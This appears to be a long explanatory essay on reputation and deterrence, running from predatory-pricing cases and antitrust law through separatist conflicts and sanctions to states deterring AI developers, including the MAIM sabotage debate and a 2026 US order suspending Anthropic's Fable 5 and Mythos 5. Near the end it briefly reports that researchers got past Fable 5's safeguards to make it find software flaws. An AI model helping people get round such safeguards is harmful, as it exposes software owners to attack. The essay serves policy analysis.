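A fight can also cost very little compared with what it protects. In Sacramento, California, a cable television monopoly spent about $1 million to defeat a new competitor, with offers that included basic service for $1 a month and free colour televisions. By its own estimate, keeping its monopoly saved it $16.5 million a year. It later paid $12 million to settle the competitor's lawsuit, which brought the total to about $13 million, still less than one year of competition would have cost. Nobody else tried to enter. In internal papers, the company wrote of sending a message to the competitor's bankers, so the fight again had a financial motive as well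 as any reputational one.

The choice of cases may exaggerate how well predation works, because economists have mostly studied firms that became famous monopolies, and a company that ruined itself in a price war is less likely to have left an archive. Case studies also miss firms that were deterred from entering, which biases the evidence in the other direction. Entry data from many markets can reduce both problems because they include markets that nobody entered. *Predatory reputation in US airline markets* uses such data and finds some support for the idea that potential entrants learn from an incumbent's past behaviour.

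### American courts and the recoupment test

American courts have become much more sceptical of predatory-pricing claims than these studies suggest they should be. From the late 1930s, small firms won most of their cases against large ones that undercut them, including some that Bolton and colleagues think they should have lost. In 1975 the law professors Phillip Areeda and Donald Turner proposed that courts should condemn only prices below average variable cost, which is the total cost of labour, materials and anything else that rises with output, divided by the number of units produced. The share of reported cases that plaintiffs won fell from 77 per cent to 8 per cent in the next seven years, then rose to 17 per cent over the following ten.

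In *Matsushita* (1986), American television makers accused their Japanese competitors of conspiring to sell below cost for many years. The Supreme Court rejected the claim as implausible and cited a consensus among commentators that predatory pricing schemes are "rarely tried, and even more rarely successful".

The Court cited McGee's article and a 1969 study by Roland Koller, who found that firms had attempted predation in only seven of 23 court cases with adequate records, and succeeded in four. *Predatory Price Cutting and Standard Oil* (Dalton and Esposito, 2007) calls McGee's influence on antitrust policy "astonishing". Nicola Giocoli's *Predatory Pricing* (CPI Antitrust Chronicle, 2022) argues that Chicago scholars focused on predatory pricing because they had to demolish the traditional story to attack the wider law on monopolies.

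Koller's figures are weak evidence that predation is rare. Richard Zerbe and Donald Cooper found predation in 27 of 40 cases in a similar set updated to 1982. Both studies also left out disputes that ended in a settlement or a forced sale, which may have been among the strongest cases. Most of Koller's cases date from a period when a large firm that undercut a small local one was very likely to lose in court. If that risk deterred predation, a low rate of predation would not show that the law was unnecessary.

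*Brooke Group* (1993) added the recoupment test. Liggett, a small cigarette maker, had introduced cheap cigarettes in plain packets. Brown & Williamson launched its own version and sold it below average variable cost for 18 months, until Liggett gave in and raised its prices. The list price of the cheap cigarettes later rose by 71 per cent.

Liggett still lost. The Supreme Court held that a plaintiff must prove both that the price was below some measure of cost and that the predator was likely to recover its losses through higher prices later. Brown & Williamson had only about 12 per cent of the cigarette market, so it could not keep prices high for long unless its larger competitors raised theirs too, without any agreement to do so. The Court did not believe Brown & Williamson could rely on them to do that.

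Bolton and colleagues think the Court left out Brown & Williamson's most important gains. Punishing Liggett might have discouraged other companies from cutting prices, including prices of branded cigarettes. Brown & Williamson would also have earned less if Liggett had continued to undercut everyone. Neither gain depends on the price of plain-packet cigarettes rising enough to cover the losses on them. But Liggett's lawyers had not presented this theory, so the Court did not rule on it.

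In the six years after *Brooke Group*, federal courts reported 37 decisions on predatory pricing. Defendants won 34 of the cases, and the other three settled. Many of the claims were weak. In 12 cases, the defendant had less than 40 per cent of the market or plainly lacked the power to raise prices afterwards. In *Advo*, a case about newspaper advertising, a federal appeals court accepted that a reputation theory "makes economic sense" but found no facts to support it.

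The US government tested the theory in court in *United States v. AMR* (2003), a case against the parent company of American Airlines. When small low-fare airlines began flying from American's hub at Dallas–Fort Worth, American matched their fares and added flights. After they withdrew, American cut flights and raised fares again. The government argued that American would recover its losses partly on other routes from Dallas, because low-fare airlines would be afraid to enter them.

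American won without a trial, and the appeals court upheld the result. The court rejected all of the government's methods of showing that American had priced below cost, so it did not have to decide whether a reputation on other routes could count as recoupment. The judges said they approached predation claims with caution, but no longer with the incredulity of earlier courts.

### Europe does without recoupment

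In the leading European case, the Dutch chemical company AKZO supplied bleaching agents to British flour millers and related chemicals to plastics makers. When ECS, a small British rival that also supplied millers, began selling to AKZO's plastics customers, AKZO threatened to attack ECS's flour business and then cut its prices to ECS's customers.

In 1991 the European Court of Justice ruled that a dominant firm that prices below average variable cost is presumed to be abusing its position. Prices between that level and average total cost, which also includes fixed costs such as buildings, are abusive if they are part of a plan to eliminate a competitor. In *Tetra Pak* (1996) and *France Télécom* (2009), the Court added that the European Commission does not have to prove that the firm could recoup its losses.

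The European Commission can therefore win a case without relying on reputation, though reputation can help to explain why a dominant firm would choose to lose money. An American plaintiff needs it to explain how a predator could make money. In its 2009 guidance on enforcement priorities, the Commission recognised that a dominant firm might be seeking a reputation for predation if its conduct affected several markets or successive periods of possible entry. The Commission's draft guidelines on exclusionary abuses, published in August 2024, keep the AKZO cost tests and do not require proof of recoupment.

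The European rule can penalize a firm that fights every entrant out of habit and never recovers its losses. American law would excuse the firm, on the reasoning that consumers enjoyed the low prices and did not face higher ones later. But if the firm's behavior deters other entrants, consumers lose the benefits of that competition. The European rule may also discourage a dominant firm from making price cuts that would have done no lasting harm.

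### Should a reputation count as recoupment?

Bolton and colleagues propose to keep the American test but let plaintiffs use a reputation to meet it. A plaintiff would still have to show that the market was open to predation, that the price was below cost and that recoupment was likely. The gain could now come from a different market or a later period. To rely on it, the plaintiff would have to establish four facts:

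- The predator dominates several markets and faces competition in only some of them, or it dominates one market and can expect a series of entrants.
- The reputation reinforces another predatory strategy, such as cutting off a rival's finance or pretending to have low costs.
- The predator sought the reputation deliberately, as shown by its plans, its publicity or its repeated use of the tactic.
- Potential entrants saw what happened to the victim. They need not know that predation was the cause.

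Some critics used Selten's backward induction to argue against reputation theories of predatory pricing. Bolton and colleagues answer that real firms rarely know which market is the last, that rivals cannot be sure why a firm is cutting its prices, and that people in laboratory experiments do not play as the induction predicts.

A more serious objection is that the proposal would punish ordinary price competition. A firm with many branches often matches a local competitor's price in one town. If the competitor fails and nobody else enters, a court could take the lack of entry as proof that the firm had scared everyone off. But an efficient firm's low prices would also deter entry, because they would leave little profit for an entrant. Its managers may well have written aggressive memos about the competitor too. Large firms that feared such lawsuits might keep their prices up, and consumers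 would lose the benefit of competition in the towns where it was strongest.

The main protection against this is the requirement that prices be below cost. Bolton and colleagues would also let a firm defend a below-cost price by showing that it had a legitimate purpose, such as building up a new product. These safeguards would protect most ordinary price cuts, but only if courts could measure costs reliably. Bolton and colleagues call cost measurement in court "inevitably complicated and uncertain", and the case against American Airlines failed because of problems with it. They also note that supplying one more copy of a software product costs almost nothing, so a short-run cost test would offer a rival almost no protection. They would include the cost of developing the product, which gives a court more to estimate and more room for error.

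Requiring a second predatory strategy also protects efficient firms, but it would let some predatory firms escape liability. Bolton and colleagues included the requirement because they feared that plaintiffs could too easily accuse a firm of irrational toughness. The incumbent in Milgrom and Roberts's model relies on a reputation for such toughness and needs no second strategy. Under the proposal, a court would have to find it not liable, even if it had fought one entrant only to deter the next and had succeeded.

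## Governments that face one challenger after another

Governments often give the same reason for fighting as the chain store, which is to deter later challengers. President Harry Truman defended his 1950 intervention in Korea by saying that doing nothing would invite aggressors to strike elsewhere. On this view, the war was worth fighting even for a country that cared little about Korea itself.

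The economist Thomas Schelling made the general version of this argument during the Cold War, when he described a state's commitments as interdependent. In its strong form, the claim is that how a state handles a territorial dispute with one country in Asia affects what a different country will dare to do in Europe, even over a different kind of issue. The state then resembles the incumbent chain store, because every rival watches how it responds to challenges anywhere in the world.

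### What a state's record can tell a challenger

Political scientists define resolve as a state's willingness to risk war to get what it wants. A state's reputation for resolve is what others believe about that willingness, based mainly on its past actions.

A threat can be credible without any reputation. If a state has an army, everyone knows it will defend its capital, whatever its record, so it is known to be a strong incumbent in that encounter. The record is useful only when observers are unsure of something, such as how much a government cares about a distant island or how many casualties it will accept. These are facts about the state's interests, so a reputation and a judgement of present interests are harder to separate than they seem.

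Selten's chain has the same payoffs in every town, whereas a state may care a great deal about one dispute and hardly at all about the next. In the earlier example of Bayes' rule, one fight raised the probability that the incumbent was strong from 10 to 25 per cent. If observers think there is only a 50 per cent chance that the motives behind that fight also apply to the next dispute, the probability for that dispute rises only to 17.5 per cent. The less alike the disputes are, the less a fight in one can deter challengers in the others.

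### A dominant state whose costs vary

*Reputation and Hegemonic Stability* (Alt, Calvert and Humes, 1988) models the reputation of a hegemon, a state powerful enough to maintain an international order. Some scholars thought hegemons maintained order through generosity, and others thought they used coercion. The paper shows that a single model with repeated play and incomplete information can account for both.

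Alt and colleagues applied this approach to Saudi Arabia, the dominant oil exporter. In their model, the cost of punishing other producers varies at random, and the Saudis know the present cost but not future ones. Alt and colleagues interpret the oil price collapse of 1985–86 as a Saudi effort to reinforce a reputation for low costs and to discipline high-cost producers outside the OPEC cartel, such as Britain and Norway.

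Changes in the incumbent's cost of fighting could explain why fights break out at irregular intervals, which the basic Kreps–Wilson model cannot explain. Rivals don't know when the cost will be low, so some will challenge the incumbent when it is willing to fight. But part of the cost has to last from year to year. If each year's cost were unrelated to the last, Norway could have learned nothing from a price war in 1986 about the incumbent's cost of fighting in 1987.

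The case is weak evidence for the model, though. Saudi Arabia had been losing sales for years because it held back output to support the price, and it may simply have wanted its customers back. Because the model's timing is random, it would also have fitted a price war in almost any other year.

### Separatists as entrants

A country with many ethnic minorities is closer to Selten's game. The government is the incumbent, each minority may one day demand autonomy or independence, and the others can see how the government treats the first to do so. Walter tested this comparison in *Building Reputation* (2006), some years before she and Tingley tested it in the laboratory.

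Walter predicted that governments would be less willing to accommodate a separatist movement if the country had many ethnic groups and if the land that might later be disputed was valuable. Data on movements between 1956 and 2002 supported both predictions. Governments that refused one challenger were also less likely to face a second or third. In *Information, Uncertainty, and the Decision to Secede* (2006), Walter argued that ethnic groups decide whether to challenge partly by looking at past concessions.

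The theory would help to explain why the economic, military or symbolic value of a territory accounts for only some of the wars that states fight to keep one, as Griffiths (2017) observes in *Who Counts?*. *Reputation and Civil War* (Walter 2009) argued that Indonesia fought in East Timor and Aceh to show its other minorities that they would suffer if they tried to secede, rather than to maintain its sovereignty there.

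In *SDM*, Sambanis, Germann and Schädel (2018) rechecked Walter's statistics. Walter's main analysis covered 86 movements in 51 countries and ranked each government's response on a scale from no accommodation to independence. Walter had recorded some accommodation in 41 per cent of the 51 cases that Sambanis and colleagues could compare with their own data. If a movement had a 41 per cent chance of accommodation, Walter's estimate implies that five more ethnic groups in the country would lower that chance to about 23 per cent, and ten more would lower it to 11 per cent. The effect is large, but its standard error is half the size of the estimate, so the true effect could be close to zero.

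Sambanis and colleagues counted 450 movements in the same period. Walter's sample contained too many violent movements and too few from rich democracies. Walter also missed many concessions, recording no accommodation for the Nagas and the Tripuris, who had received their own states within India, or for the Eritreans, who had become independent. Sambanis and colleagues found at least some accommodation in 96 per cent of the cases that appeared in both datasets.

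Some of this gap comes from a generous definition of a concession. Morocco's 1988 agreement to hold a referendum in Western Sahara, for example, counts as an independence concession, although the vote never took place. But counting only concessions that governments had almost fully carried out still gives a figure of 84 per cent. Under either definition, the number of ethnic groups no longer had a significant effect. In a new random sample of about 100 movements, governments with more ethnic groups were, if anything, more willing to make concessions.

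This is strong evidence against the prediction about numbers, but a weaker test of the chain-store logic. Once there are enough later entrants to make a fight worthwhile, adding more changes little. In the Milgrom–Roberts model, the share of entrants that cannot be deterred matters more. A government facing 30 minorities, half of which will rebel whatever it does, may have less reason to fight than one facing ten that it can deter. Sambanis and colleagues likewise suggest that governments consider their own resources and the strength of each challenger. Data for a better test are forthcoming. Germann's *SDM 2.0* describes an extended set of 502 movements up to 2020, with details of how the government responded to each.

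Governments can also fight for reasons other than reputation. Butt (2017), in *Why Do States Fight Some Secessionists but Not Others?*, points to external security, because a secession can quickly shift the balance of power between the state and its foreign rivals. In the 1980s and 1990s India treated separatists in Kashmir more harshly than those in Assam, and it was more violent in Punjab after 1987 than before. The number of ethnic groups in India can't explain these differences, since it was the same in every case.

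The evidence that the number of future encounters matters is stronger in a different setting, where governments back rebels abroad. The economist Silve reports that a state is more likely to support a rebellion by its ethnic kin in a neighbouring country if it has more kin groups nearby. These groups are also more included in politics at home when their potential sponsor has more such ties, as they would be if their governments feared the sponsor's reputation for backing rebels.

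### Which concessions attract more rebels

Walter may be right that concessions encourage other groups, even if governments don't behave as she predicted. In *Reputation, Concessions, and Territorial Civil War*, Bormann and Savun studied 723 ethnic groups in 120 states between 1946 and 2013. They found that new civil wars over territory were more likely after a government had granted autonomy to another group, but mainly when that group had fought for it.

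The effect appeared only among groups that had neither autonomy nor a share in the central government. In the first year after such a concession, their chance of starting a war was more than 2.5 percentage points higher than it would otherwise have been. The difference almost disappeared after ten years. Autonomy granted without a war had no clear effect, though the estimate was too imprecise to rule one out.

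In India, for example, Jawaharlal Nehru's government gave way in the 1950s to largely peaceful movements that wanted states based on language, and dealt only with leaders who rejected violence. More groups then demanded their own states but did not organise armed revolts. From the late 1960s Indira Gandhi negotiated with extremists to weaken moderate rivals in her own party, and violent movements spread across the north-east. In 1989 a rebel leader of the Bodo people said that the government negotiated only with groups that "show their force".

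Nehru's concessions attracted entrants, as the chain-store model predicts, but those entrants were peaceful. Bormann and Savun count only new wars, so their results don't show how many peaceful demands a concession invites. A government that mainly wants to avoid war can acquiesce early without undermining that aim. If it fights first and then acquiesces, it goes through a war and also shows other groups that rebellion works.

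### Sanctions and the weapons programmes that never began

The United States has also faced a series of governments that might want nuclear weapons. Miller (2014) argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* that since the late 1970s, American sanctions have deterred states from starting nuclear programmes but have failed to stop programmes already under way. Congress passed laws in that period that made the threat of sanctions credible, and the United States began to impose sanctions regularly.

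Suppose ten governments would like a nuclear weapon, and eight of them would lose more from sanctions than they would gain from the weapon. The threat of sanctions keeps those eight from starting a weapons program. The other two can't be deterred, so they go ahead, and sanctions don't stop them. A researcher who looks only at the sanctions that were imposed finds two failures out of two, although the threat worked on eight governments out of ten.

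Scott Morton had the same difficulty with the shipping cartels, whose price wars involved only the lines that entered. But the absence of a challenge doesn't prove that deterrence worked, because a country without a weapons programme may never have wanted one. Researchers need some way to distinguish potential challengers that were deterred from those that were never interested.

Miller compared countries by how much they depended on the United States. According to Brown University's profile *Nicholas Miller*, nearly a dozen countries began nuclear weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980 and only a couple have done so since, and the more dependent countries were more likely to abstain. South Korea and Taiwan gave up programmes they had started, even though they faced serious threats. A general loss of interest in nuclear weapons would not easily explain this pattern, but American protection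 could explain part of it, since a country that depends on the United States for its defence has less need of a bomb.

Miller's evidence also doesn't separate reputation from commitment. A government could have feared sanctions because it had seen the United States punish others or because it had read the new laws, and the second reason would apply even to the first entrant.

Sanctions also differ from the chain-store game because Selten's incumbent can't hurt an entrant who stays out, while a government that gives up its weapons programme may remain under sanctions. Miller (2019) therefore recommended making relief prompt and meaningful, and sometimes lifting sanctions imposed over other disputes. Otherwise a government already under sanctions has little to gain by stopping.

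### Whether past actions matter in a crisis

Several scholars have looked for evidence of reputations in the records of international crises and found surprisingly little. Ted Hopf found that Soviet leaders drew no conclusions about Europe or East Asia from what the United States did in less important regions. *Revisiting Reputation* (Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo, 2015) reviews this work and responds to it.

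Jonathan Mercer's *Reputation and International Politics* (1996) examined crises before the First World War and used psychology to explain why reputations may not form. When an adversary backs down, leaders attribute it to circumstances, such as a bad military position, and don't expect it to happen again. Leaders dislike it when an adversary stands firm, and they attribute that to its character. So a state could earn a reputation for resolve among its adversaries but not one for weakness.

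Always excusing an incumbent for giving in would undermine the chain-store argument more than it seems to, because a weak incumbent could then avoid the cost of fighting and still keep its reputation.

Daryl Press's *Calculating Credibility* (2005) examined how leaders assessed their opponents' threats in the 1930s and during the Cold War. If leaders judged threats by the past, their discussions should refer to earlier occasions when the opponent had backed down. Press found no evidence that either Nazi leaders or American policy-makers based their predictions on such occasions. He concluded that they relied on the opponent's power and its interests in the crisis at hand.

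Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo object that leaders may have learned about an opponent's interests from its past actions. Once leaders conclude that a state cares little about its colonies, they don't need to keep mentioning the incident that convinced them. The effects of reputation are also hard to see during a crisis, because by then leaders are concentrating on new information such as troop movements. Reputation should have more influence on whether anyone starts a crisis.

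Before Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands, a British territory, in 1982, its foreign minister, Nicanor Costa Méndez, believed that Britain had always made deals over its colonies since the Suez crisis of 1956, most recently in Rhodesia. The Argentine government therefore expected Britain not to fight for the islands, but Britain sent a fleet and retook them. The Argentine government discussed Britain's record before the invasion but not during the crisis that followed, so a study of the crisis alone would have found no sign that reputation mattered.

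If leaders can act on a reputation without ever mentioning it, documents alone can't show that it had no effect. But this also makes it harder to refute the claim that reputation matters, so Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo tested it statistically, using a record of 2,332 threats, shows of force and armed clashes between countries from 1816 to 2001. For each pair of countries in each year, they checked whether one had started a dispute with the other and whether the target had recently given way without using force. They gave older incidents less weight and ignored those more than ten years old. They also controlled for military capabilities, distance, alliances, democracy and how many disputes the target had recently been in.

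| What the target did in the previous year | Its chance of facing a new challenge |
|---|---|
| Gave way without fighting | More than doubled |
| Gave way, counting only challengers it had not given way to | About 60% higher |
| Gave way over territory | More than 15 times as high, for new territorial challenges |
| Gave way over something else | No statistically significant change, for new territorial challenges |
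| Fought and won | About a third lower |

Each row's comparison is with a country that had not done the same thing in the previous ten years. The second row matters most for the chain-store argument because it covers entrants who had only watched. They did react, though less strongly than the countries that had won a concession themselves.

These results are difficult to reconcile with the view that past actions don't matter, but they don't prove that challengers learned from those actions. A state that has stopped caring about a region may give way there and also attract new challenges because everyone already knows it no longer cares. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo found that the effect remained after controlling for lasting differences between pairs of countries, but this doesn't account for a state losing interest over time. The figure for territory probably also exaggerates the effect of giving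 way, because a country that has just conceded land has neighbours who want its land, and many countries in the comparison group have no such neighbours.

The practical disagreement is narrower than the academic one. In the online magazine War on the Rocks, a critic of Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo accepted that a state's record probably influences its adversaries, but denied that the United States must intervene in one country to coerce another. The weak effect across different issues supports the critic on this point. A state can lose something by backing down and still gain too little from a distant war to justify fighting it.

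### Whether the reputation belongs to the state, the leader or the issue

The clearest finding is that a state's reputation depends on the issue in dispute. In Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's data, states that gave way over territory were later challenged over territory more often, and the pattern was much the same for disputes over who should govern a country. It did not appear in disputes over policy, perhaps because policy disputes have less in common with one another. A government setting limits for AI developers could therefore expect little help from a record of standing firm in border disputes.

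Challengers may draw even finer distinctions. Sambanis and colleagues point out that independence for Puerto Rico, a US territory, would not necessarily set a precedent for Alaska or Texas, which are states. Challengers also learn little about how a government would treat a strong separatist group from seeing it beat a weak one. A government that can present a concession as a special case may therefore be able to acquiesce without losing much, as Kreps and Wilson's model suggests.

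A country's reputation may carry over from one leader to the next. Game theorists have studied incumbents whose type changes without outsiders noticing, but a change of president is public. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo compared countries still led by the person who had backed down with countries where that person had left office, and found no statistically significant difference in how often others challenged them. Costa Méndez, similarly, relied on a record that went back more than 20 years before Margaret Thatcher became prime minister.

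A change of leader therefore probably does not completely erase a bad reputation, but it could still have some effect. A real difference may have gone undetected, and the average may hide variation between democracies and dictatorships. Leaders who back down may also lose office because of it, and rivals may then challenge their successors to find out whether they are tougher.

A state's reputation for keeping its promises may depend more on who is in charge. A reviewer of Miller's later work, writing for the international security forum ISSF, asks whether American policy on nuclear weapons can survive the growing hostility between the parties. The reviewer cites Donald Trump's reversal of the Iran nuclear deal, which an earlier president had made. A government that gives up a weapons programme in return for sanctions relief therefore has to trust the next president as well as the current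 one.

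## Could a state earn a reputation for fighting AI developers?

A government that wants to limit advanced AI also faces one challenger after another. It can set a rule, such as a safety test that every model must pass before release, and each developer then decides whether to break it. Stopping one developer may be worse for the government than giving way, but it might make the next developer more careful. Selten and the economists who built on his game did not write about AI developers, so this comparison is an extension of their models, not one of their results.

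### Three kinds of entrant

Entry means crossing a line that the state has drawn. What the state can do about it depends on who the entrant is.

| Entrant | Example of entry | Ways to fight |
|---|---|---|
| A company under the state's own laws | Releasing a model that breaks the rules | Fines, refused licences, lost government contracts, an order to withdraw the model |
| A foreign company, or one that publishes its model for anyone to download | Offering a forbidden model from abroad, or publishing its weights (the numbers it learned in training) | Market bans, sanctions, cutting off the supply of chips |
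| A rival state's programme | Building a system that could upset the balance of power | Export controls, cyberattacks, sabotage, strikes on data centres |

A weak state would rather tolerate the model than accept the losses from stopping it, while a strong state would stop it even if no other developer were watching.

The state has the most control over domestic companies, because it can order them to switch a model off. Once a developer has published a model's weights, other people have copies, so the state can punish the developer but can't undo the entry. Entrants of one kind may also learn little from the state's success against another kind. A Chinese laboratory, for example, learns hardly anything about its own risk when Washington fines a company in California.

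### The threat of sabotage between states

The best-known proposal for deterring AI projects by force concerns rival states. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to sabotage any rival that tries to dominate the world through superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. The sabotage ranges from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. The paper calls the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

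In MAIM, the United States and China are both incumbents and entrants, and they meet repeatedly. This is closer to Kreps and Wilson's war of attrition between two long-lived rivals than to Selten's game, in which one incumbent faces a series of different entrants. In the war of attrition, a weak incumbent profits only if its rival gives up at the start.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that doubts MAIM would work, lists seven conditions for successful deterrence in *Refining MAIM* (2025). Three are about the line the other side must not cross: nobody can do the harm without crossing it, the deterring state can monitor it, and the state can communicate it clearly. Two more are that others believe the state is able and willing to carry out its threat. The last two are that the threatened loss exceeds the gain from crossing the line, and that the other side takes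 gains and losses into account.

A reputation for resolve helps with only one of these seven, the belief that the state is willing to fight. A state known for fighting developers can still fail to deter a project that it can't detect or can't stop.

MIRI doubts that sabotage would stop a well-funded project. Developers closely track a model's performance during training, so they would probably notice interference and could return to an earlier saved version. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. AI hardware may be spread over many sites with different equipment and operators, which would make it even harder to sabotage it all.

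Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that AI development is currently very vulnerable. Data centres are too large and hot to hide underground easily, security at most laboratories is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Fixing all this would take time and money that a developer needs for the race. MIRI accepts that sabotage would cause delay, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to. The value of a delay depends on what the state does with the extra time.

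### Whether anyone can see the fight

A fight deters later entrants only if they know that it happened and who started it. Selten's entrants see what happens in every town. An AI company whose training run fails after a cyberattack may not know that anybody attacked it, and if it does, it has good reasons to keep quiet.

In the earlier illustration of Bayes' rule, an open fight raised the probability that the incumbent was strong from 10 to 25 per cent. Suppose instead that the state attacks a project in secret, so that others see only that the project failed. If half of such projects would fail even without an attack, the failure raises the probability to only about 14 per cent.

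Secrecy also protects a state that gives way, because leaving a project alone looks much the same as sabotage that didn't work. The state keeps most of its reputation without having to fight. Covert sabotage therefore makes sense mainly for a state that wants to stop this particular project even if nobody else ever hears about it.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM doesn't need attribution, because the risk of sabotage can deter a developer no matter who the saboteur is. This is plausible, since a fourth developer may well hesitate after three ambitious projects fail in suspicious ways, even without knowing which government was responsible. But then no single state earns the reputation, and each would prefer to leave the next attack to the others.

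MIRI's essay also draws on tabletop exercises in which players acted out a race between the United States and China. The two sides often sabotaged each other's projects in secret, and both kept progressing, but more slowly. MIRI concedes that the sample is small. The outcome is what one would expect when neither side means its sabotage as a public warning.

### Whether the next developer thinks its case is similar

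Hendrycks and colleagues' main example of a line is an "intelligence recursion", in which many AI systems do AI research without human researchers. MIRI objects that AI takes over research gradually, so a developer can advance in small steps, none of which clearly crosses the line, and that a model built to be good at programming will probably also be good at AI research. MIRI adds that a recursion might move too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that under most projections there would be months or years to respond.

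They also argue that deterrence doesn't need an exact red line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response. The generals have never specified how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested the threshold.

That example works because an attack on a country's power grid is unlike ordinary business. AI developers release stronger models all the time, so each can tell itself that the project the state attacked was more dangerous than its own. A vague line also gives the state less reason to fight, since it can always excuse doing nothing by saying that nobody has crossed the line yet.

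Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a line can be too vague, and give "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) as an example. They recommend continual talks between governments, backed by mild sabotage early on to show what a state won't tolerate. This early sabotage would have to be visible and attributable to work as a signal, although MAIM can work without attribution when it relies on wrecking projects.

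### How many encounters are left

A weak state has a reason to fight only while there are later developers to deter. In the Kreps–Wilson model, an entrant stays out if the incumbent's reputation is above *b*ⁿ, where *n* is the number of encounters left, including her own, and *b* is the highest risk of a fight that she will accept. The table shows how many encounters must remain for a developer to stay out if the state's starting reputation is δ.

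| Developer's possible gain and loss | *b* | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.01 | δ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain equals loss | 0.5 | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| Gain is 9 times the loss | 0.9 | 22 | 44 | 66 |
| Gain is 99 times the loss | 0.99 | 230 | 459 | 688 |

The bottom row may be the relevant one for a rival state. Hendrycks and Khoja quote an objection from the political scientist Iskander Rehman and colleagues, who point out that a country that stops its own AI programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged. Either way, it has no programme. A country that tries and is sabotaged loses only what it spent. If a programme costs 1 and success is worth 100, the country gains 99 if it succeeds and loses 1 if it is sabotaged.

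If sabotage only causes delay, the threat is weaker still. A country that kept even a 2 per cent chance of success after the attack would expect to win 2 for an outlay of 1, so sabotage alone would not deter it. The other state would have to threaten something besides the programme, such as the country's wider economy or armed forces. MIRI calls this deterrence by punishment and considers it much more likely to lead to uncontrolled escalation.

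If current forecasts are right, a state won't have time for hundreds of encounters with AI developers. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, says AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. It gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

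Suppose a state meets one developer at its line every month. It would have 13 encounters from December 2026 to the end of 2027, which is enough for every case in the top row of the table and for none in the other rows. Another year would bring the total to 25, which would also be enough when the gain is nine times the loss, but only if developers already thought there was a one-in-ten chance that the state was strong.

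A state can increase the number of encounters by setting more rules. Kreps and Wilson found that splitting the same market into many small contests left only the last few exposed to entry. By analogy, a government might do better with minor rules that apply often, such as deadlines for reporting accidents, than with a single ban on superintelligence. A developer gains little by breaking a minor rule, so *b* is lower, and everyone sees more often how the government reacts. But developers would have to believe that a government willing to fine a company for a late report would also block a product worth billions.

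### When one success would be decisive

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate every other country. If that is right, the first project to succeed might also be the last that other states face. A rival government that expected to lose everything by acquiescing would then be a strong incumbent, and its threat to fight would be credible without any record of past fights.

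This certainty would not protect the state's earlier lines. Suppose everyone knows that the state will attack a decisive project and that it loses more than it gains by fighting a lesser one. The developer of the decisive project will then expect an attack whatever happened before. The state therefore has no reason to fight in the second-to-last encounter and, by Selten's induction, no reason to fight in any earlier one, although the last encounter now ends in its favour.

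Rivals could thus advance step by step until only the decisive step was left. MIRI calls this "salami slicing" and compares it to the way aggressors test commitments in Ukraine and Taiwan. The state would then have one chance to act, and sabotage would help it only if it worked, because there would be no later encounters in which the state could benefit from a reputation for fighting.

In practice, nobody will know for certain which project is decisive, so reputation matters again. By acting early, a government shows its rivals that it takes the danger seriously, which they may doubt if it ignores several worrying projects. In this case, rivals learn more about the government's opinion of AI than about its tolerance for losses.

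### The American order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, the US government made an American company withdraw two models it had just released. This is probably the clearest case so far of a state fighting an AI developer where other developers could see it.

On 2 June, President Donald Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the order asked companies to voluntarily give the government access to new models up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. It also ruled out any mandatory licence.

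Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week later. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while a small number of trusted partners received Mythos 5 for defensive cybersecurity.

On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter forbidding it to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, as News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

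The stated reason was that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The immediate cause seems to have been a report by Amazon researchers, who had got past Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify several software flaws. Anthropic complied, but argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the finding was narrow and didn't justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

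Lutnick eased the restriction on 26 June with a second letter that allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter's praise for "significant progress" in talks with the company. On 30 June the Commerce Department withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to general use the next day.

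In return, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also refused more harmless requests. It also promised the government more early access to major new models, staff to work alongside government testers, and a large amount of computing power.

### What other developers saw

Other developers could easily have missed the fight. The government sent its order to one company, Anthropic, in a confidential letter, and Just Security, a legal forum, noted that the government had not published the order, the reason for it or its legal basis. Other companies found out because Anthropic announced the order and Bloomberg published the letter four days later, as the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* recounts.

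By July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the agency responsible for export controls, was using the episode as a warning. Asked in Congress whether the government could make the next company cooperate, he replied that companies now knew the agency had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models", according to S&P Global (2026). Scherer's demonstration effect depends on this kind of publicity.

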